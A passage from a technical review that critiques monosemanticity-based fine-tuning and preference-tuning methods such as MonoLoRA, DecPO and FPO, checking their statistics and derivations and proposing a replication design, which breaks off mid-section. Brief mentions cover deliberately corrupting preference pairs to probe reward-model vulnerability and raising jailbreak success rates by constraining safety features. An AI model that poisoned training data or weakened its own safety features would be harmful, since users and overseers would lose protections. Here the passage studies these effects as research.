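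The differences of 0.6 and 1.2 points in the BeaverTails scores and 0.08 points in the ShieldGemma average after Dolly are much smaller than such a spread. The ShieldGemma gap after SST-2 is harder to judge because the scores are so much lower, but the odds of a harmful answer can be compared. They rise by a factor of 2.3 in the SST-2 gap, from 3.53% to 7.90%, and by a factor of 1.7 in the widest spread that Fraser and colleagues report, from 73% to 82%. Chance in training is therefore a less likely explanation for the SST-2 gap, but it remains possible because Fraser and colleagues tested other models on other prompts and trained for at most five epochs, not 20.

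Task accuracy also varies from run to run. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 (a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points) over five seeds on COPA, a commonsense reasoning test. COPA was among the most variable tasks, and SST-2 is probably steadier, but a 2-point gap between single runs needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

If the safety gap on SST-2 is real, MonoLoRA's smaller update, rather than monosemanticity, could explain it. A ReLU removes on average half of a vector's squared length when positive and negative entries are equally common. Three ReLUs leave an eighth, so with the same random matrices, MonoLoRA's update is about √(1/8) ≈ 35% as long as LoRA's. Training can make up for this by increasing the weights, but at equal learning rates MonoLoRA may have changed the model less. Lowering LoRA's scaling factor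 from 4 to 1.4 would shrink its update by the same proportion.

Fewer epochs might help too. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed elevated as fine-tuning continued. Twenty passes through 5,000 sentences is a lot for a task with two possible answers. Zhang and colleagues compared MonoLoRA with LoRA at only one setting. As with their image experiments, a comparison with a milder version of the ordinary method is the one most likely to change the conclusion.

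### Low rank and wrong labels

None of the MonoLoRA experiments used wrong labels. For ordinary LoRA, Steele argues that low rank alone provides resistance to them. For a *d* × *k* weight matrix and rank *r*, the thin matrices hold *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers. Of these, *r*² are redundant, because an invertible *r* × *r* matrix and its inverse can be inserted between the thin matrices without changing their product. The update therefore has *r*(*d* + *k* − *r*) free parameters. According to Steele's theorem, once the number of training examples exceeds this, the update can't reproduce some labellings. Random errors are hard to reproduce, so the model has to rely on the patterns that the correct labels share.

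The bound can't explain much about Llama 2. With *d* = *k* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, the bound for a single matrix is 8 × 8,184 = 65,472, which is 13 times the 5,000 training examples Zhang and colleagues used. Even at rank 1 it would be 8,191. With 64 adapted matrices, the model has far more free parameters than it needs to memorise every label. Steele also cautions that the theorem guarantees only that some labelling can't be fitted, and that it should serve as a qualitative guide for classification, since a classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary.

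The effect does appear when there is more data per parameter. Steele used LoRA to fine-tune DistilBERT, a small language model, on AG News, a dataset of news articles in four topics. With 40% of the labels wrong, updates of rank 32 and 64 came close to fitting all the training labels after 50 epochs, while updates of rank 2 and 4 did not.

Another part of Steele's theory gives the best rank as proportional to

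(*n*/(*d*(1 + η)))^(1/(2α + 1))

where *n* is the number of examples, η the noise rate and α a measure of how quickly a higher rank improves the fit to the true pattern. Steele puts α between 1 and 2 for typical tasks. For α = 1, raising the noise rate from 0 to 40% divides the best rank by the cube root of 1.4, which would lower it from 8 to about 7. So even if the formula is right, wrong labels are hardly a reason to choose a different rank. At 30% noise, the best rank on AG News was about 8, but Steele doesn't report the same search with clean labels.

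The timing of learning may matter more than capacity. In Steele's measurements on AG News with 30% noise, LoRA learned the correct labels before it memorised the wrong ones. Steele attributes this to correctly labelled examples pushing the weights in similar directions, so that their effects add up, while wrong labels push in many different directions. This pattern supports early stopping, but ordinary networks usually show it too.

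Plain LoRA was hard to beat in these tests. With 30% wrong labels on AG News, it reached 91.53% accuracy, compared with 91.66% for label smoothing, a standard remedy that makes the training labels less certain, and 91.46% for Steele's method. That method trains one update of rank 4 and another of rank 16, then flags the examples that only the larger one can fit. It found 91% of the wrong labels, and 91% of the examples it flagged were mislabeled, so it is useful for cleaning data even though it doesn't raise accuracy.

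Steele did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so these experiments don't show that low rank protected the model. LoRA and MonoLoRA both used rank 8, so low rank couldn't explain a difference between them. In a test of MonoLoRA with wrong labels, the LoRA baseline may already be fairly robust.

### Nonlinear updates without sparsity

MonoLoRA's higher task scores might also come from its update being nonlinear, whether or not it is sparse, because a nonlinear update can represent changes that a linear one can't. In *AuroRA*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) placed a nonlinear layer between LoRA's two matrices and credited the resulting gains to greater expressive power. Their layer combines tanh, a smooth curve from −1 to 1, with a flexible curve that training adjusts. Neither is designed to produce zeros, and tanh keeps negative inputs negative.

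AuroRA outperformed LoRA with far fewer trained parameters. On eight image datasets, a standard vision model averaged 85.1% accuracy with AuroRA and 77.6% with LoRA, and AuroRA trained about an eighth as many parameters. On commonsense questions, Llama 3 8B averaged 83.6% with AuroRA and 80.8% with LoRA. These gains show that a nonlinear update can beat LoRA without aiming for monosemantic units. Zhang and colleagues, however, attribute MonoLoRA's results to less overfitting, which is nearly the opposite of greater expressive power. Training accuracy would help distinguish these explanations, since a more expressive update should fit the training set better and a regularised one worse, but Zhang and colleagues report it only for images.

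On SST-2 itself, however, AuroRA scored only slightly higher than LoRA with RoBERTa-Base, 95.2% against 95.1%, or about one more sentence classified correctly. These scores also suggest that the LoRA baseline of Zhang and colleagues was weak. RoBERTa-Base has 125 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as Llama-2-7B, yet it scored higher with LoRA than the larger model did with either LoRA (92.78%) or MonoLoRA (94.84%). Part of the reason may be that Zhang and colleagues used only 5,000 of the roughly 67,000 training sentences.

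The choice of nonlinear function mattered little. When Dong and colleagues replaced tanh with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, scores on four image datasets fell by 0.1 to 0.4 points. Sigmoid, whose output is always positive, did worst on all four, scoring 0.3 to 0.7 points below tanh. These results don't support the idea that non-negative values help, although the rest of AuroRA's update could still be negative. Dong and colleagues report no results with a plain ReLU.

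The paper's theoretical argument for greater expressive power is weaker than its results. It states that for any target matrix *M* of rank above *r*, the nonlinear update can get strictly closer to *M* than LoRA can at rank *r*. This is false if closeness is measured by the largest error over inputs of a given length. The update depends on the input only through *r* numbers, and all of them are zero for some inputs. For such an input *x*, the update gives the same output for *x* and −*x*, while *M* gives opposite outputs, so the error on one of them is at least the length of *Mx*. For some such *x*, that error is at least as large as the largest error of the best rank-*r* matrix. A nonlinear layer between the matrices can help when the ideal change to the model is nonlinear, or can reduce the average error over particular inputs, but it doesn't help in general.

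### Separating noise from the rest of the update

Other researchers have tried to make LoRA robust to noisy training data without sparse or monosemantic features. *Noise-Robustness Through Noise* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents LoPE, which assigns noise to a separate part of the update and then removes that part. LoPE has one shared matrix that compresses the input and several matrices, called experts, that expand it again. A small network, called the router, sets how much each expert contributes.

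LoPE first trains one expert and the shared matrix on data deliberately damaged by shuffling words, inserting or deleting characters, and adding random numbers to the model's representation of each token. It then freezes this "poisoning expert" and trains the others on the original data, with the frozen expert still contributing to the output. When the model is in use, LoPE switches the poisoning expert off. The hope is that this expert absorbs whatever the model learns from noise, so the other experts don't learn it.

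The tests used 10% of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, and added noise at a rate of 5%. That rate is low compared with the estimates of 8% to 38.5% that Wang, Guo and colleagues cite for real datasets. The noise damaged the instructions but not the answers, so it resembles typing errors more than wrong labels. They compared LoPE with LoRA and four other fine-tuning methods, but not with methods designed for noisy data, arguing that LoPE can be combined with those.

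## Preference tuning with decorrelated or sparse features

DecPO adds a decorrelation penalty to direct preference optimization (DPO). Yan and colleagues reported that DecPO beat plain DPO on all three language models and all three datasets they tried. They took this as evidence that training should encourage monosemanticity, contrary to an earlier proposal to suppress it. But their penalty depends on how similar a model's activations are for different inputs, and that similarity can be low even when no neuron matches a concept. Some of the gains also amount to only one or two test items. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in preference tuning, and the best-documented attempt did only slightly better than DPO.

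### The proposal to suppress monosemantic neurons

Jiachuan Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one that developed NCL, asked in *Learning from Emergence* (2023) why large models can do things that small ones can't. They suggested that large models have a smaller share of monosemantic neurons, and that suppressing these neurons during training should therefore improve a model without making it larger.

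Their method has to find these neurons during training without labels for the concepts, so it compares each neuron only with its own history. It assumes that a neuron for a single concept is quiet on most inputs and responds strongly to the others. It scores each neuron by the squared distance between its current value and its average so far, divided by its variance. A neuron with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 that reaches 3.1 scores (3.0/0.3)² = 100. Switching such neurons off isn't enough to make them polysemantic, so the method sets each one's value to its average and reverses the gradient that flows back to it. Training then pushes the neuron towards its average.

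The gains were small. The language model BERT improved from 79.6 to 80.2 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and to 80.5 with tuned settings. Swin, an image network, gained between 0 and 0.3 points.

These gains are weak evidence that monosemanticity is harmful. A neuron that responded rarely but strongly to dogs, violins and oceans could score as high on the monosemanticity measure as one that responded only to dogs. One update with the method lowered the score by only 0.013%, so halving it would take about 5,300 updates if that effect compounded. Pulling extreme activations back towards the average is also a form of regularisation, which could add half a point regardless of what the neurons represent.

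### Monosemanticity and model size

Yan and colleagues questioned the link with size. The evidence for it came from Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes, and from a measure that Gurnee and colleagues had derived from toy networks. The measure multiplies a neuron's bias, a constant added to its input, by the length of its list of weights. If *n* mutually exclusive concepts share two dimensions, the product is

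cos(2π/*n*)/(cos(2π/*n*) − 1)

which is 0.33 for three concepts, 0 for four, −0.45 for five and −1 for six. A higher product therefore suggests fewer concepts per neuron.

By this measure, Pythia-410M is more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, as the proposal predicts, but Pythia-1B is less monosemantic than the larger Pythia-1.4B. Yan and colleagues found no consistent relationship with size among GPT-2 models either. The 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter versions are more monosemantic than the 355-million-parameter one, but GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters, is less monosemantic than all three. They add that such comparisons may be unreliable because the models also differ in training data and methods.

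This removes one argument for suppressing monosemantic neurons, but it doesn't affect the results on GLUE and images, since Yan and colleagues didn't repeat those experiments. The measure is also doubtful outside toy networks. Other things being equal, a neuron with a more negative bias fires less often. That neuron would be more polysemantic according to the product, but more monosemantic according to the share of zeros, the proxy Zhang and colleagues used for MonoLoRA.

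### How DPO fits its training pairs

The case for encouraging monosemanticity rests on what DPO does inside a single model. Each training example has a prompt *x*, a better answer *y*⁺ and a worse answer *y*⁻. If π is the probability that the model gives to an answer and π_ref is the probability from the frozen starting model, the loss is

log(1 + *e*^(−*m*)), where *m* = β [ log(π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π_ref(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π_ref(*y*⁻|*x*)) ]

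Here *m* is the reward margin, and β is a constant, often 0.1. Training starts with *m* = 0 and a loss of 0.69. If the log-probability of the better answer rises by 3 and the log-probability of the worse answer falls by 2, *m* is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. If the gap between the two log-probabilities grows by 50 from its starting value, *m* is 5 and the loss is 0.007.

DPO assumes that the probability of people preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards. When the data contain a single verdict on each pair, the best fit is a probability of 1, which requires an infinite difference. The loss therefore never reaches zero, and widening the difference always lowers it. With few pairs, the model can widen the difference by using anything that happens to distinguish the preferred answers in the training set, such as their length.

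### Does DPO make neurons monosemantic?

Yan and colleagues applied DPO to three GPT-2 models and found that the product of bias and weight length rose in the earlier layers and fell in the later ones. They measured only the top 100 dimensions, because DPO barely changed most parameters. Llama models have no biases, so for Llama-2-7B they measured decorrelation, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between activations for two different inputs. DPO clearly increased decorrelation across 1,000 inputs from each dataset. They conclude that training should encourage monosemanticity to make models more capable.

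A correlation is not enough to support that conclusion. DPO also often makes a model's answers longer, but nobody would expect longer answers alone to improve its alignment.

Their other evidence is a finding by Lee and colleagues that DPO makes GPT-2 less toxic by dampening a few "toxic neurons". Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this explanation on four models, using the same 24,576 training pairs. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average activations after DPO. In GPT-2 Medium, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, whereas DPO lowered it to 0.210, so the toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect. In the other three models, they accounted for 2.5% to 16.5%.

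Most of DPO's effect on toxicity came from small shifts across all the neurons that Yang and colleagues examined. Slightly more than half moved away from toxicity, and the rest moved towards it. When they copied the activations of all the neurons that moved away, they reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect, going by the published toxicity scores. DPO may still make the average neuron slightly more monosemantic, but it doesn't work mainly through a few neurons dedicated to toxicity.

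### The decorrelation penalty

DecPO adds the following penalty to DPO's loss:

‖*zz*ᵀ − *I*‖²

Here *z* is a table of activations from one block of the model, with a row for each input, and every row has length 1. Each entry of *zz*ᵀ is the cosine similarity between the activations of two inputs, and the diagonal entries are 1 because they compare each input with itself. *I* has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of *zz*ᵀ and *I*, so two inputs with a similarity of 0.6 add 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 to the penalty, and two with perpendicular activations add nothing.

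Yan and colleagues give the penalty a weight of 0.0001 and apply it to a single block (Llama-2-7B has 32). Their formula doesn't specify whether each row is a whole answer or a token. If each row is an answer and a batch has eight, the weighted penalty is at most 0.0001 × 8 × 7 = 0.0056, less than 1% of DPO's starting loss, though it could still matter late in training, when DPO's gradient has shrunk. If each row is a token, 500 tokens could bring the weighted penalty to 25, far above DPO's loss. Anyone repeating the experiment should check which one the code uses before choosing a weight.

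### Why decorrelated inputs don't imply monosemantic neurons

Rotating all the activations together doesn't change the cosine similarities between inputs, even if it makes every neuron mix several concepts. Low similarities therefore can't show that neurons match concepts.

Perfectly monosemantic neurons can receive the highest penalty. If one neuron responds to toxicity and the other does not, two toxic prompts both have the activations (1, 0) and a similarity of 1. The penalty pushes these activations apart, even though the first neuron is responding as a monosemantic neuron should. This conflict is likely when most inputs in a dataset concern the same thing.

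Decorrelation can also rise without changing which concepts neurons respond to. Activations in language models often have a large component that is the same for every input. For example, if two inputs have activations (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1), their cosine similarity is 25/26 ≈ 0.96. If training removes the shared 5, the similarity falls to 0, even though the other two neurons haven't changed.

In self-supervised learning, penalties of this kind usually compare dimensions rather than inputs. That version wouldn't identify concepts either, because if all dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, they stay uncorrelated under any rotation.

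As further support, Yan and colleagues report that DecPO made activations sparser. They measured sparsity by the variance across a representation's dimensions, reasoning that a few large values among many small ones give a high variance. But the variance also grows with the overall size of the activations. For example, the variance is 4 for (2, −2, 2, −2), which has no zeros, but only 0.75 for the sparse (2, 0, 0, 0).

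### A counterexample to the derivation

Yan and colleagues also derive the link between decorrelation and monosemanticity from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. In a linear network, the activations are *Z* = *WX*, where each column of *X* lists the concepts in one input and each column of *W* is the direction for one concept. They assume that *W*ᵀ*W* is a diagonal matrix *D*, so that no two concepts overlap, and that *X*ᵀ*X* = *I*. Then

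*Z*ᵀ*Z* = *X*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*WX* = *X*ᵀ*DX*

They set this equal to *D*, which is wrong in general. Take two concepts with *D* = diag(1, 3) and two inputs, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The inputs are perpendicular and have length 1, so *X*ᵀ*X* = *I* holds. Multiplying out gives

*X*ᵀ*DX* = [2 1; 1 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The two inputs now have a cosine similarity of 1/2, even though the network could store each concept in its own neuron. The penalty would treat this network as partly polysemantic.

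The equation does hold when all the entries of *D* are equal. Even then, the conclusion about neurons doesn't follow. A diagonal *W*ᵀ*W* rules out superposition, but the concepts' directions may not line up with neurons, so every neuron can still be polysemantic. For example, if *W* is a rotation by 45 degrees, *W*ᵀ*W* = *I*, but each neuron mixes both concepts.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strict proof of the relationship and that they compared pairs of samples without building a labelled set of concepts. The preference-tuning results are therefore the main reason to take DecPO seriously.

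### Results for three Llama models

The toxicity data pair toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia text. The test prompts come from a collection designed to provoke toxic continuations. In the cognitive reframing data, the model must produce a positive thought about a situation. In the sycophancy data, a user profile includes a view, and the preferred answer disagrees with it. GPT-3.5 judged each output with a yes or no.

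| Score (%) | Prompt only | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | SimPO | L1 penalty | DecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, toxicity | 16.0 | 26.0 | 44.0 | 42.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 base, reframing | 13.3 | 31.7 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama 2 base, sycophancy | 20.0 | 20.0 | 11.1 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama 2 chat, toxicity | 18.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 2 chat, reframing | 66.7 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
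| Llama 2 chat, sycophancy | 44.4 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 46.7 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3, toxicity | 38.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3, reframing | 81.0 | 72.5 | 78.3 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | 2.2 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model and uses the average log-probability per token. The L1 penalty here applies to the activations.

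DecPO beat DPO in all nine comparisons, by 7.5 points on average. On toxicity, its lead was 12 and 13 points with the Llama 2 models but only 1 point with Llama 3. Yan and colleagues call DPO the best baseline on toxicity for the Llama 2 models, but with the base model the L1 penalty scored higher than DPO, at 50, and DecPO beat it by 6 points. They also write that the L1 penalty was inferior to DecPO in every set-up, although on toxicity with Llama 3 it scored 58 and DecPO scored 57. They report an average improvement of 3.8 points for Llama 3, but this is the improvement over DPO. Over the best baseline on each dataset, the average improvement is (−1.0 + 0.6 + 4.5)/3 = 1.4 points.

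The L1 penalty depends on individual neurons, because it is lower when activity is concentrated in a few of them. If monosemantic neurons caused DecPO's gains, the L1 penalty should arguably have helped too. But it beat DPO in only five of the nine rows, and its average gain was only 0.6 points. This is only weak evidence against the monosemantic explanation, because an L1 penalty can shrink activations without making neurons more monosemantic.

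### Small test sets and ambiguous scores

The toxicity scores are all whole numbers, which suggests there were 100 test prompts. In that case, the gains of 12 and 13 points for the Llama 2 models are 1.7 and 1.9 standard errors if we treat the samples as independent. Combined, they are 2.6 standard errors, so the choice of prompts alone is unlikely to explain both. The 6-point lead over the L1 penalty is only 0.9 standard errors. Testing on all 1,199 prompts from the same collection, as Yang and colleagues did, would reduce the standard error of the 12-point gain from 7 points to 2.

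Most of the sycophancy scores are multiples of 1/45, which suggests a test of 45 items. On the Llama 2 base model, DecPO's 22.2% would then be ten correct answers and the untrained model's 20.0% would be nine, a difference of one item. DecPO's lead over DPO would be five items on that model and two on Llama 3. For the Llama 2 chat model, however, the scores for DPO (68.0%), the L1 penalty (67.0%) and DecPO (74.0%) don't fit 45 items, while the other three scores do, so the six methods may not have been evaluated on the same test.

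The direction of the sycophancy scores is also unclear. Yan and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to return YES if an answer is sycophantic, but they treat higher scores as better. They presumably counted the NO answers. If they counted the YES answers, as the instructions for the other two datasets require, DecPO produced the most sycophantic models.

In the toxicity evaluation, an output passes only if it continues the text and is not toxic, so a refusal counts as a failure. Most of the chat models' responses began with something like "sorry, I can't", which explains why the Llama 2 base model outscored the chat model. DecPO's 13-point gain with the chat model could therefore come from fewer refusals, less toxicity or both. Someone who wanted a safer model would need to see the refusal and toxicity rates separately.

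### The choice of layer

DecPO's performance depended heavily on which block received the penalty. The best blocks were in the middle of the model for toxicity and near the start for cognitive reframing. Yan and colleagues attribute this to differences in monosemanticity between layers. They don't describe a separate validation set for choosing the block, and if they chose it by test score, the reported gains are too high.

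With 100 prompts and a true pass rate of 44%, one measured score has a standard error of about 5 points. Even if the penalty did nothing, the best of eight independent scores would average about 7 points above the true rate. The inflation should be smaller here, because all the versions answer the same prompts and so tend to fail on the same ones. Still, it could account for a good part of a 12-point gain. DPO's score isn't inflated this way, because DPO has no layer to choose.

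### Slower overfitting as the alternative

Even if DecPO's gains are real, the penalty may simply slow DPO's overfitting, as Yan and colleagues suggest. They argue that DPO learns shortcuts to widen the reward margin, and that the penalty makes the model use more varied features. The results partly fit this explanation. With the Llama 2 base model, DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning on sycophancy, which Yan and colleagues attribute to limited data, and DecPO removed that disadvantage.

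Their measurements during training are less convincing. Decorrelation rose quickly at the start of DPO and then fell, which they interpret as overfitting. It fell less with DecPO, but DecPO rewards decorrelation directly, so we would expect this even if overfitting were unchanged.

The reward margins are harder to reconcile with their account. DecPO had larger margins than DPO on both the training and evaluation pairs. The larger evaluation margin is a good sign, but if DPO overfits by making training margins too large, a remedy should usually shrink them, much as NCE lowered training accuracy for image networks. DecPO may instead have helped the model learn faster, or its gains may have come from something the margins don't measure.

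The most useful missing comparison is with simpler ways of restraining DPO that don't depend on what any neuron represents, such as stopping earlier or raising β. A higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. To reach a margin of 5, the log-probabilities of the two answers must move apart by 50 when β is 0.1 but only by 10 when β is 0.5. Azar and colleagues, whom Yan and colleagues cite on overfitting, proposed another option, a loss that targets a fixed gap between the answers instead of an ever wider one.

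### Holding SAE features in place

A more direct way to bring monosemantic features into preference tuning is to use the units of an SAE. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2024) does this with feature-level constrained preference optimization (FPO). Hanqi Yan and Yulan He worked on both this paper and DecPO.

FPO builds on an earlier method, TDPO, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with those of the starting model. For Gemma, with its vocabulary of about 260,000 tokens, a text of 1,024 tokens requires more than 250 million probabilities. FPO replaces this comparison with a much smaller one:

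1. Pass the representation at one layer through a frozen SAE with 16,000 units, for both the current and the starting model.
2. Average each unit's activation over the tokens of the answer.
3. Take the units with the largest activations in either model and compute the mean squared difference between the two models.

The loss then discourages changes to these units on the worse answers. Since the starting model never changes, FPO can compute that model's codes once and store them, which reduces memory use by about 17% compared with TDPO.

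Yin and colleagues tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare FPO's answers with those of other methods. A 50% win rate means the two methods tied.

| FPO's win rate (%) against | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | TDPO-2 | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, AlpacaEval 2 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 52.2 |
| 2B, AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 54.7 | 51.7 | 50.9 | 51.1 |
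| 2B, Arena-Hard | 53.2 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 51.4 |
| 9B, AlpacaEval 2 | 52.4 | 51.0 | 49.9 | 51.8 |
| 9B, AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 51.2 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| 9B, Arena-Hard | 53.4 | 51.2 | 49.5 | 51.0 |

Yin and colleagues claim an improvement of more than 5 points over the best existing methods. Their only win rate above 55% is against supervised fine-tuning, which involves no preference tuning. Against DPO, FPO won 50.8% to 51.7% of comparisons. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and Arena-Hard has 500, so the standard errors are about 1.8 and 2.2 points. None of the six results against DPO differs clearly from a tie. The 54.0% win rate against TDPO-2 does, but it falls to 50.9% after adjusting for length, which suggests that GPT-4 Turbo picked FPO's answers partly because they were longer.

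Besides using an SAE, FPO differs from DPO in dividing an answer's log-probability by the answer's length, as SimPO does. Yin and colleagues measured how often each tuned model gave the better answer in a training pair the higher probability. The rate was 59.9% for DPO, 63.4% for SimPO, 64.1% for FPO and 64.2% for TDPO-2. SimPO achieved most of FPO's gain over DPO without constraining features, and TDPO-2 matched FPO without an SAE. The SAE saves memory, but these results don't suggest that it makes preference tuning more effective.

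The constraint worked best at layers near the output. Yin and colleagues explain that layers after the SAE receive no gradient from the constraint, so placing the SAE early leaves much of the model unconstrained. This fits their description of FPO as an efficient approximation to TDPO's constraint on output probabilities. Testing whether the sparse features matter would require applying the same squared-difference penalty to the layer's ordinary representation, and their main results don't include that comparison. When Morelli and colleagues made a similar comparison for image models, the ordinary representation did almost as well on most datasets.

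The features did help Yin and colleagues control what the model learned. Without a constraint on units related to French, the tuned model answered in French 80% of the time. With the constraint, it did so 3% of the time, compared with 45% for German and 50% for Italian. Constraining units related to safety raised the success rate of attacks from 30% to 80%, while constraining units related to harmful content lowered it to 5%. An SAE can therefore help engineers choose which behaviour to affect, which is different from improving preference tuning overall.

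### SAE features in reward models and steering

More recent work mostly uses SAEs to make preference tuning easier to inspect or less resource-intensive. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a pretrained SAE into a reward model, the network that scores answers in many forms of preference tuning. The reward model learns from ordinary pairs of better and worse answers, and users can trace each score to a small number of features.

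*SparseRM* (2025) uses an SAE to find directions related to human preferences. It measures how strongly an answer's representation points in each direction, and a single small layer turns these measurements into a score. The resulting reward model beat most standard ones on three preference tasks with less than 1% as many trained parameters. It can then score new answers and supply preference pairs for further rounds of DPO. Because this design is close to an SAE probe, it raises the same question of how well an equally small classifier would do on the original representation. Training few parameters can limit overfitting whether or not the directions are monosemantic.

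Two other methods don't change the language model's weights. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) uses SimPO's loss and the UltraFeedback dataset to train an adapter that adjusts SAE features while the model runs. Researchers can examine what preference tuning has taught the model because all the learned changes pass through these features. *DSPA* (2026) adjusts SAE features according to the prompt, as a more transparent alternative to DPO that uses less compute.

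Beating DPO would not be enough to show that such methods benefit from sparse features, because editing ordinary neurons can also lower toxicity more than DPO does. Yang and colleagues edited the activations of neurons according to their alignment with a toxicity direction, with no SAE and no change to the weights. With one setting, this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's toxicity score to 0.183, compared with 0.241 for DPO. It also reduced the overlap between the model's continuations and real Wikipedia text from 0.225 to 0.193, while DPO reduced it only to 0.221, so part of the improvement came with a loss of general language quality.

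*SAFER* (2025) comes closest to the problem of wrong labels. It trains an SAE on a reward model's activations and keeps the features rated most relevant to safety. It then uses these features to choose which preference pairs to corrupt, to test the reward model's vulnerability, or which to clean. The sparse features help to find bad labels before training, as the comparison of two LoRA updates did in Steele's experiments, but they don't necessarily make the reward model more resistant to the errors that remain.

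## Designing a replication that could settle the question

A replication has to separate the effects of three things that changed together in the original experiments: how well the classifier was regularised, the geometry of the representation, and how closely its dimensions matched concepts. The best place to start is linear probing on frozen image features, which takes little compute to repeat and produced the largest reported gain.

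### The replication record

Web and preprint searches by title and by claim found no independent rerun of Zhang and colleagues' noise tests and no later use of MonoLoRA or DecPO. The searches didn't cover full citation lists or conference reproducibility tracks, so a rerun could still exist.

Cui and colleagues came closest to a replication when they retrained ordinary and NCL networks to compare with their own method. Over three seeds, accuracy on ImageNet-100 with clean labels averaged 68.3% for ordinary features and 69.6% for NCL, and NCL again had much higher semantic consistency. This confirms that NCL makes dimensions purer without reducing accuracy on clean labels. But their main experiments include no wrong labels, so the 13.6-point gain has not been replicated.

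Other researchers have applied the idea in new settings. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) compares dense and sparse self-supervised features using linear probes trained on one labelled example per class. In its search for photographs similar to one of a cat with a laptop, ordinary contrastive features returned both cats and laptops, while sparse features returned mostly cats, except at the most extreme sparsity. *Beyond Spectral Decomposition* (2024) includes NCL in a comparison on ImageNet-100, but it measures how well the dimensions separate factors and does not test resistance to label noise.

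The original papers are also less independent than they look, because Yifei Wang co-wrote the NCL paper, the robustness paper by Zhang and colleagues, and the DecPO paper by Yan and colleagues.

### An exact rerun first

A replicator should run the published code unchanged before adding controls. If ordinary features don't reach about 34.5% and NCL features about 48.1% at 90% noise on ImageNet-100, there is no gap to explain yet. Accuracy on clean labels helps locate the problem. For ordinary features, about 66.8% suggests the classifier uses the projector's output, and about 68.7% suggests it uses the backbone's.

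The code is public, but the installation instructions in Zhang and colleagues' repository download a different repository, called non_neg. Both depend on a September 2022 version of a training library. A replicator should therefore record exactly which files produced each result, along with the optimiser, the learning rate and the average length of the feature vectors.

### Choosing the measure in advance

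The replicator should choose a measure of monosemanticity before seeing any accuracies. Filus and Pokuciński found that their Tversky score and the similarity-based MonoScore sometimes rank models differently, so a replicator who chose later could pick whichever score fits the accuracies. The term "semantic consistency" also refers to two different measures. Cui and colleagues count every image on which a dimension exceeds a tiny threshold, while *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes counting only the images that activate the dimension most.

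Counting a fixed number of top images is better because the score then doesn't depend on how often a dimension is active. ImageNet-100 has 50 validation images per class, so the measure could be the share of a dimension's 50 most activating images that belong to their most common class. A perfect class detector would score 100%, while a dimension with random values would score about 6%. The most common class among 50 random images usually appears three times.

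A plain average can still mislead if the classifier relies mainly on a few dimensions. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the most dominant quarter of SAE features scored 61.8% for monosemanticity, against 64.1% for the rest. The replicator should therefore also report an average that weights each dimension by its contribution to the classifier's scores. As a check, the replicator should randomly rotate the features and confirm that both averages fall clearly. If they don't, the measure isn't detecting a match between dimensions and concepts.

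### Equal tuning for every kind of feature

Every kind of feature needs the same search over L2 penalties and stopping times. Wang and Zhang tried penalties spanning a factor of 100,000, a sensible range, but they list early stopping and self-supervised features among the things they didn't test. Before the search, the replicator should multiply each representation by a constant so that all have the same average squared length. Otherwise, the same penalty or learning rate would restrain some classifiers more than others.

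Three signs would reveal bad tuning:

- The best penalty lies at the edge of the range, so a better one may lie beyond it.
- Accuracy rises when some labels are made wrong, as it did for NCL on CIFAR-100.
- At 90% noise, the classifier matches far more than 10% of its training labels, so it has memorised errors.

The replication must also report whether its validation labels are clean, because a few clean labels can be as useful as many noisy ones. For the nearest-average classifier, 90% noise with 100 classes reduces the effective size of a training set by a factor of at least 121, so the 126,688 training photographs of ImageNet-100 are equivalent to at most about 1,050 correctly labeled ones. Someone with 1,000 clean validation labels could do about as well by training on those alone. At this noise rate, the replicator should therefore tune on held-out noisy labels, which still rank classifiers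 correctly on average when the noise is symmetric.

At 40% noise, the same factor is only 1/(1 − 0.4 × 100/99)² = 2.8, so CIFAR-100's 50,000 training labels are equivalent to about 18,000 clean ones. A clean validation set of 1,000 is a minor advantage by comparison.

### Copies that change one property at a time

Three altered copies of the features can separate the possible causes:

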